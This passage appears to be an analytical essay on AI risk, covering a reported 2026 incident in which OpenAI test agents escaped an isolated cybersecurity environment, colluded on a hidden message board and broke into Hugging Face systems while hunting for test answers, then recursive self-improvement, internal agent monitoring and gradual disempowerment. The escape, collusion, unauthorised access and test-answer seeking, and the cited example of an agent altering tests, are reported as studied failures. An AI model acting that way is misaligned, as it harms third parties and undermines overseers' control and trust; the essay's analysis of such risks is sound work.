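In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models in an environment that it had tried to isolate from the internet. The models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.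 An unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was working with Hugging Face on the incident. It later asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to assess it independently. Their 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report, and focused on a secret message board where the agents had worked together, according to Fortune (2026).

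The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it had been working out what it could do, and had behaved rather cautiously. OpenAI had also said that the models were only trying to solve the test problem.

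This is a problem for the idea that bounded tasks keep AI safe. A cybersecurity test looks bounded because it sets the problems and the place to solve them, but the bounds must also cover how the agent solves them. If a test rewards only solved problems, the agent's score doesn't drop when it breaks into another company, which is why Drexler wanted developers to penalise side effects.

Drexler also listed conditions that make it easier for AI systems to collude, including similarity between the systems and repeated interactions that every system can observe. OpenAI's agents seem to have nearly met both, since a single model drove most of the incident and the agents worked together on a shared message board. Drexler was writing about systems that answer questions, and he thought developers could prevent collusion by making the systems diverse and limiting what they know about one another.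 So the incident doesn't refute him, but it suggests a company in a hurry may not build the arrangement he described.

### Bad fences or bad aims?

Some people blame the break-in mainly on permissions and containment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. A heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the incident as unsafe. That is somewhat reassuring about the products, although an attack is easier to recognise after it has been studied.

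If poor containment was the whole problem, break-ins should become rare once OpenAI tightens its networks and responds to alerts, even if its models keep improving and nobody changes how they pursue goals. Incidents should happen mostly where safeguards are loose, as in internal testing. That pattern would support Narayanan and Kapoor, because the models would have gained power only where people had been careless about withholding it.

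Others think the models themselves were at fault, because they pursued a goal beyond what OpenAI had authorised. OpenAI accepts that their actions were misaligned with their assigned tasks. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour first appeared in the company's research environment in May, more than two months before the break-in, and the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. An ordinary program in the same environment would have stayed there despite the security failure.

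On this view, repairing the barriers will stop particular break-ins but won't remove the tendency behind them. We should expect the same models to keep trying unauthorised shortcuts in other settings, including shortcuts that break no barrier. A coding agent might alter a test so its program passes, and our year-round travel agent might use a loophole that its owner would have forbidden. We should also expect more capable models to find more of these shortcuts and, unless training changes this, to use them.

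The two explanations are compatible, and OpenAI is acting on both. It plans stronger network protections and regular security tests. It also plans to monitor the reasoning that models write out before they act, and to change how it trains and audits them. If incidents then become rarer, it will be hard to tell which measures worked. Counting attempted break-ins as well as successful ones would help, because good containment should reduce only the successes, while a drop in attempts would suggest that the models themselves had changed.

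For now, outsiders depend heavily on OpenAI for this kind of evidence. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their analysis doesn't cover the weeks from May onwards when the behaviour developed. Counting attempts to get out of a test will also become less informative if models get better at recognising tests. A model that makes fewer attempts may have become better behaved, or it may only have recognised the test.

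## Can gradual change be noticed and corrected?

The fifth premise is that people can notice and correct a gradual change. To do so, they have to see the change, respond before it has gone too far, and still have enough power to make the response last. A defender of the continuity argument could see the response to the Hugging Face break-in as normal correction, since within two months outsiders had analysed the break-in and OpenAI had planned repairs. The premise needs more support than this, because a gradual change, unlike a break-in, may have no specific date or victim.

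### Why electricity took forty years

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best case for the premise in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which separates four processes that people often lump together as "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns a method into products, such as a phone assistant for pubs. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread that follows. After an AI company releases a better model, a pub chain still has to decide who will deal with the calls it gets wrong.

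Their main historical example is the electric factory. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity. Factory owners who installed electric power in their existing buildings gained little. The large gains came after they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training people differently and giving workers more autonomy. Each industry had to work out the details by trial and error.

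In forty years a country can hold ten elections, write safety codes for wiring and train a generation of inspectors. If AI spreads about that slowly, the people who have to correct its effects will have plenty of time.

Narayanan and Kapoor also mention the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Automated high-frequency trading probably played a part, and regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too far. The example is slightly odd for this premise because the crash was sudden, but automated trading had been growing for years, and regulators introduced the new curbs only after the crash. This suggests that people correct a gradual change once it causes a visible failure, provided they can recover from the failure and still have authority over the system.

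### Many users, little extra output

In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Most of them used it rarely. According to figures in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, it therefore accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, and it raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Either end of that range would mean that an hour of work done with AI was about a quarter more productive. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent of adults after three years, but they were expensive, so the comparison probably makes AI's spread look more impressive than it was.

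In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said in 2026 that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years (cited in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. Since productivity is output divided by labour, these forecasts imply that firms will use about 0.6 per cent less labour, which is a small change compared with ordinary recessions.

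Use is also uneven. In 2025, Anthropic found that people in Singapore used its Claude models 4.6 times as much as expected for the country's working-age population, while people in India used them 0.27 times as much as expected. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* describes this concentration as typical of new technologies, though it says AI is spreading faster and more intensively than twentieth-century technologies did.

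The AI Futures Project cites much more dramatic figures. In one study, 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and in another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. These figures measure how many people use AI, whereas the executives reported on results, so both could be right.

Whether gradual change is noticed may depend more on how the doctors adopted AI than on how many did. When a hospital buys software to predict sepsis, managers hold meetings, sign a contract and train the staff, and each stage gives somebody a chance to object. A doctor who types a treatment plan into ChatGPT skips all of this. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow institutions to give society time to adapt, but a product that people adopt individually can spread before anyone in charge knows there is anything to review.

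Weak effects on output are good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but waiting for stronger effects would be a poor way to detect the change early. If a government had waited to regulate electricity until it affected the productivity figures, it would have started about forty years after the first power station opened.

### The slope of Everest

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that the role of automation in AI research will increase gradually, because even a very steep exponential curve has no breaks in it. They compare such a curve to Mount Everest, where every point is about as high as the point a millimetre away, but skiing down would still be dangerous.

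Whether change is too fast depends on how quickly people can react. Suppose a legislature needs 18 months to notice a new capability, hold hearings and pass a law. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of task that models can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. In 18 months, tasks would become about six times as long at the old rate and about 23 times as long at the new one. At the new rate, if agents could do an afternoon's work when the legislature started, they could do more than two weeks' work by the time the law passed. Performance in real offices is well behind performance on the tests used to measure this growth, but a constant lag would delay the growth without slowing it.

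The forecasters also think that Narayanan and Kapoor study the wrong adopters. Hospitals and courts are among the most cautious institutions in any country, but the forecasters expect the boldest adopters to set the pace. They pay most attention to AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model as soon as it exists, and few regulations prevent this. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

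This argument is stronger for some threats than for others. The boldest adopter matters most in an arms race or a cyberattack, because a single reckless organisation can cause a disaster or force its rivals to keep up. Productivity and employment depend much more on the average firm, so the cautious majority slows change in those areas.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress inside a laboratory has little direct effect on them. That seems right for hospitals, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test, and the model mainly responsible had never been on sale.

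### AI that helps to build AI

Change would become less gradual if AI sped up its own development. Anthropic has published more about this than most companies. In May 2026, Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than the quality.

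Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects the real figure was somewhat lower. People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues note that an influential 2025 study by Becker and colleagues found that AI made experienced programmers less productive.

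Some of the evidence comes from measurements rather than staff opinions. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview was making it 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. This is impressive, but the goal is fixed in advance and a computer can check the result.

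Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked models to propose the next step. Mythos Preview's proposal beat the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a model from the previous November. However, Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, and another copy of Claude judged the answers.

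In September, Anthropic released a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It grades research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "leads" at the level just below full autonomy, where it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and had full autonomy in none of it.

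To get this figure, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how much of each kind of task AI was doing, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. Using a company's own product to assess how much work that product does is awkward, although a consistent bias would distort the estimated share more than its trend over time.

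These figures don't directly measure how much faster models are improving. Amdahl's law applies here, as it did to booking flights. If writing code took 60 per cent of the time on a project, doing it eight times as fast would make the whole project only about twice as fast. METR's estimate of the overall effect at Anthropic is also about a doubling, with wide uncertainty. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at the company.

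### When a feedback loop can sustain itself

Almost every technology helps to improve itself a little, as when people use computers to design better computers. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this effect is strong enough in AI for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if companies stop adding researchers and computing power.

In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. Working against this loop is the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find. The model measures each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if

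r × e × c > 1,

where r is the return to research effort, e is the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI, and c is the gain in capability from better algorithms.

They estimate r at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. So each time efficiency doubles, researchers need twice the effort to keep improving it at the same pace. They estimate c at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index as the measure of capability, which means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index.

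The loop therefore sustains itself if those 4.5 points at least double the research effort, which means each point must add about 15 per cent. If each point added 9 per cent, effort would rise by only about 47 per cent, and progress would slow unless companies hired more people or bought more chips.

The best available estimate is that each point on the index raised engineers' productivity by about 9 per cent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. The estimate assumes that AI made little difference to engineers at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain. The fourfold figure comes from the staff poll, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, so the true return may be lower than 9 per cent.

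However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points made engineers only 30 per cent more productive and the last eight brought the rest of the fourfold gain. Each of the later points would then have a return of about 15 per cent, close to the threshold. Nobody has published the data that would settle this, but Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months.

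They give several reasons why the loop might stall. New ideas need testing, which uses scarce computing power. AI may quickly find the easy improvements and then struggle with the rest. It may also become much better at tasks with checkable answers, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at the untidy work that makes up most of the economy. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters about a related possibility, that the computing power effectively available for AI would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predictions, gave it 8 per cent.

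### Would anyone see it start?

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same kind of loop and concludes that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible, and that its onset isn't tied to a particular level of capability. If the pace of progress starts to rise by 2 per cent a month, it will be 13 per cent higher after six months, which today's noisy measures could easily miss. After three years it will have doubled. Progress can also be rapid for other reasons, such as increased spending by companies, so an alarm that responds only to speed could go off when there is no self-amplification.

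In the model, several organisations that share improvements can also form a self-amplifying system together, even if none of them would be one alone. A regulator that examined each AI company separately might therefore correctly conclude that no company's own loop was strong enough to be self-amplifying, but miss that the industry as a whole was.

People outside AI companies have little data for detecting gradual change. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much the companies spend running AI systems as researchers, a figure their formula depends on. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says more generally that governance, evaluation and the data needed to track AI's effects are struggling to keep pace with the technology.

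Even inside a company, people now see only a tiny part of what AI agents do. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in all. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human, according to Mint. This is a sensible use of limited human attention, but it means people learn of a slow change in the agents' behaviour only if the software flags it as important.

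Still, some people have noticed that AI research is speeding up. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both urged a slower pace of development in September. Anthropic has also called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause development, but President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. A lack of awareness is therefore only part of the difficulty in this case, because people who see the same trend disagree about whether it needs correcting and who should do it.

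### Losing the means of correction

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if the feedback loop stays weak and AI improves no faster than legislatures can follow. This could happen because a slow change can remove people's means of correcting it. The argument doesn't require a sudden jump in capability or an AI that schemes against anyone.

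They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or taking their money elsewhere. But these institutions also need people in order to function. A company needs workers and wage-earning customers. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so even a dictator can't let the whole population starve. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

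If AI could do nearly all of this work, institutions would have less reason to look after people. The deliberate methods would also weaken, since a strike achieves nothing if the employer doesn't need the strikers.

The main economic effect is on who has money to spend. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so most production serves people who earn their money by working. If the money went mainly to AI systems and their owners, production would shift to serve them instead. Companies that insisted on close human oversight might lose business to faster and cheaper rivals. Some effects could come before AI can do the work, because an eighteen-year-old may decide against spending five years learning a skill that AI is expected to master.

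Culture used to depend on people too, because ideas needed people to hold them and pass them on. A sect that forbade its members to eat would soon die out. AI systems that write, recommend and read material could keep harmful ideas going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early and fairly harmless example of "Sydney", a moody, sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and this text became training data for later models. Models from other companies can now reproduce the same character after a few lines of prompting.

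The cultural part of the argument is the most relevant to whether people would notice gradual change. People usually learn that something is wrong from journalists, teachers, colleagues or friends. If AI took over many of these roles, people would learn about AI's effects on society largely from AI.

The state depends on people for force as well as money. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can resign or talk to the press. Governments have to keep enough of these people on their side, which limits what they can do to everyone else. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken that limit and could make protest less effective.

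### From a support centre to a tax base

An invented example illustrates the economic part of the argument. A support centre in a medium-sized town employs 1,000 people. The company installs an assistant that handles most calls well, and over five years it doesn't replace the 800 people who leave. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank changed course because the service had suffered or calls were piling up. In this example, the service is good and nobody is dismissed, so nobody complains. If each worker earned £25,000 and paid £5,000 in tax, the government collects £4 million a year less from the centre's wages, though it may recover much of this by taxing the company's profits and the leavers' pay in new jobs.

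A rival company has kept its staff. If wages are 60 per cent of its costs, and an assistant could do four fifths of the work for a quarter of the price, automation would cut its total costs by 36 per cent. Its managers may like their employees and still feel they have to automate too. Once the whole sector has automated, colleges drop their customer-service courses, and the union has too few members for anyone to fear a strike.

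Now suppose that accountants, lawyers and designers go the same way, and that new jobs don't replace the ones lost. Of every £100 the government raises, £70 used to come from people's wages and spending and £30 from companies. Now £20 comes from people and £80 from companies, mostly from a few AI firms. The total may be larger than ever, so the public accounts look healthy.

But the government's incentives have changed. A training course that raised someone's pay by £5,000 a year used to bring in an extra £1,500 of tax a year at a 30 per cent rate, or £45,000 over a thirty-year career. If employers no longer want the skill, the course brings in no extra tax, while a law that drives away one large AI firm could now cause a budget shortfall.

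The government could tax the AI firms and pay everyone a generous income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well on such payments for a long time while gradually losing influence, which they call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, people can't even secure basic necessities. They argue that redistribution solves the economic problem but adds to the political one, because people who used to fund the government would now depend on it for their income. The government would then have more leverage over them than they had over it.

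Their evidence for this step comes from "rentier states", which live on oil revenue or similar income rather than on taxing their citizens, and which tend to be less responsive to the public. The comparison is suggestive, but such income doesn't always have this effect. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably in part because it already had strong democratic institutions, as many countries that adopt AI will. However, Norway's government still needed Norwegians to run its schools, courts and army. In the full version of the scenario, governments wouldn't need their citizens for that work either.

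### Other slow routes to disaster

In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, from 2024, many small harms also build up, but they end in an irreversible collapse set off by a shock. AI causes a growing number of problems, such as security flaws and weakened economic and political institutions, until society is no longer resilient enough to withstand the shock. For example, a country might survive a major cyberattack in a normal year, but not after a decade in which hospital staff had forgotten how to work without software and fraud had ruined trust in the banks.

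Gradual disempowerment can happen without a shock or visible damage. The support centre, the sector and the treasury could all be doing well by their own measures. A society worried about accumulated harm should repair weaknesses and keep backups, which would also help with ordinary accidents. But these precautions would do much less to keep people influential in a society that ran smoothly without them.

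Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described another route in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like". As Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, machine learning makes us better at getting what we can measure, which could lead to a slow catastrophe as what we measure diverges from what we want. For example, a support centre that rewards short calls may get an assistant that is very good at getting callers to hang up. Christiano also worried that training could produce systems that tend to expand their own influence, and that such systems could become dominant and then cause sudden breakdowns.

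Better alignment would greatly help with Christiano's problem, because the systems in his account pursue the wrong things. It would help less with gradual disempowerment, in which every assistant may do exactly what its owner asks. The assistant in the town with the support centre, for example, answered its calls properly throughout.

### Could people still resist?

Well-aligned AI could make gradual change much easier to notice. An honest assistant could read a 2,000-page bill for a voter and explain who would gain from it, or warn a union that its bargaining power was shrinking. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar proposal for AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with fast-moving institutions.

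Good advice wouldn't be enough by itself. Suppose 100 companies each ask an honest assistant whether to automate. It tells them that automating will raise their profits, but that if all 100 do it, the tax base will shrink and everyone's children will have less influence. Each company still does better by automating, whatever the other 99 decide. The assistants could help the companies or their governments negotiate a binding agreement, which people have often found too slow and complicated. So the reply is strong, but it depends on people using AI to coordinate as well as to compete.

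Another reply is that owners and voters in the support-centre story would keep their formal power. Shareholders could still dismiss a board, and a parliament could still tax AI firms or order them to keep people in charge of important decisions. On owners, Kulveit and colleagues respond with Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is less gloomy than they suggest, since many aristocrats stayed comfortable and lost power to people with interests much like their own. But it does show that people can keep legal ownership while losing much of their influence.

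Formal power also lasts only while somebody carries out the decisions. A minister who orders an AI-run tax office to change its rules has to rely on the system to obey and needs an independent way to check that it has. This is an argument for keeping people in the jobs that carry out such orders while they are still easy to find, even if machines become cheaper.

Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the first step, in which AI replaces most human work. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that when machines take over a task, its value tends to fall, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. Earlier automation followed this pattern. They expect a growing share of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI. The disagreement is over whether some valuable work will always remain out of AI's reach. We can't fully answer that from history, because no earlier machine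 could compete with people at nearly every mental task.

The evidence for gradual disempowerment is thin so far. Most of the executives in the 2026 survey had seen no effect on employment, and workers' share of income has been stable for a century, with no sign of a collapse. People can also still obstruct AI's expansion. In America, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

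We should be careful about taking comfort from employment and pay, however. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, because people become more productive at the rest, and then collapse shortly before full automation. If this model is right, good pay is weak evidence about what will happen later. The theory of gradual disempowerment would also be hard to test, because stable or rising wages would fit both that theory and the view that AI is a normal technology.

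Other measures might show sooner which of the two views is right. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that limits on AI's role will be hard to maintain if they are costly or if other countries don't adopt them.

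A government could nevertheless copy stock exchanges, which decide in advance how far prices must fall before trading stops. It could require a public review if the share of its revenue that comes from working people falls below a level set now. It would be better to make that rule while those people still pay most of the taxes.
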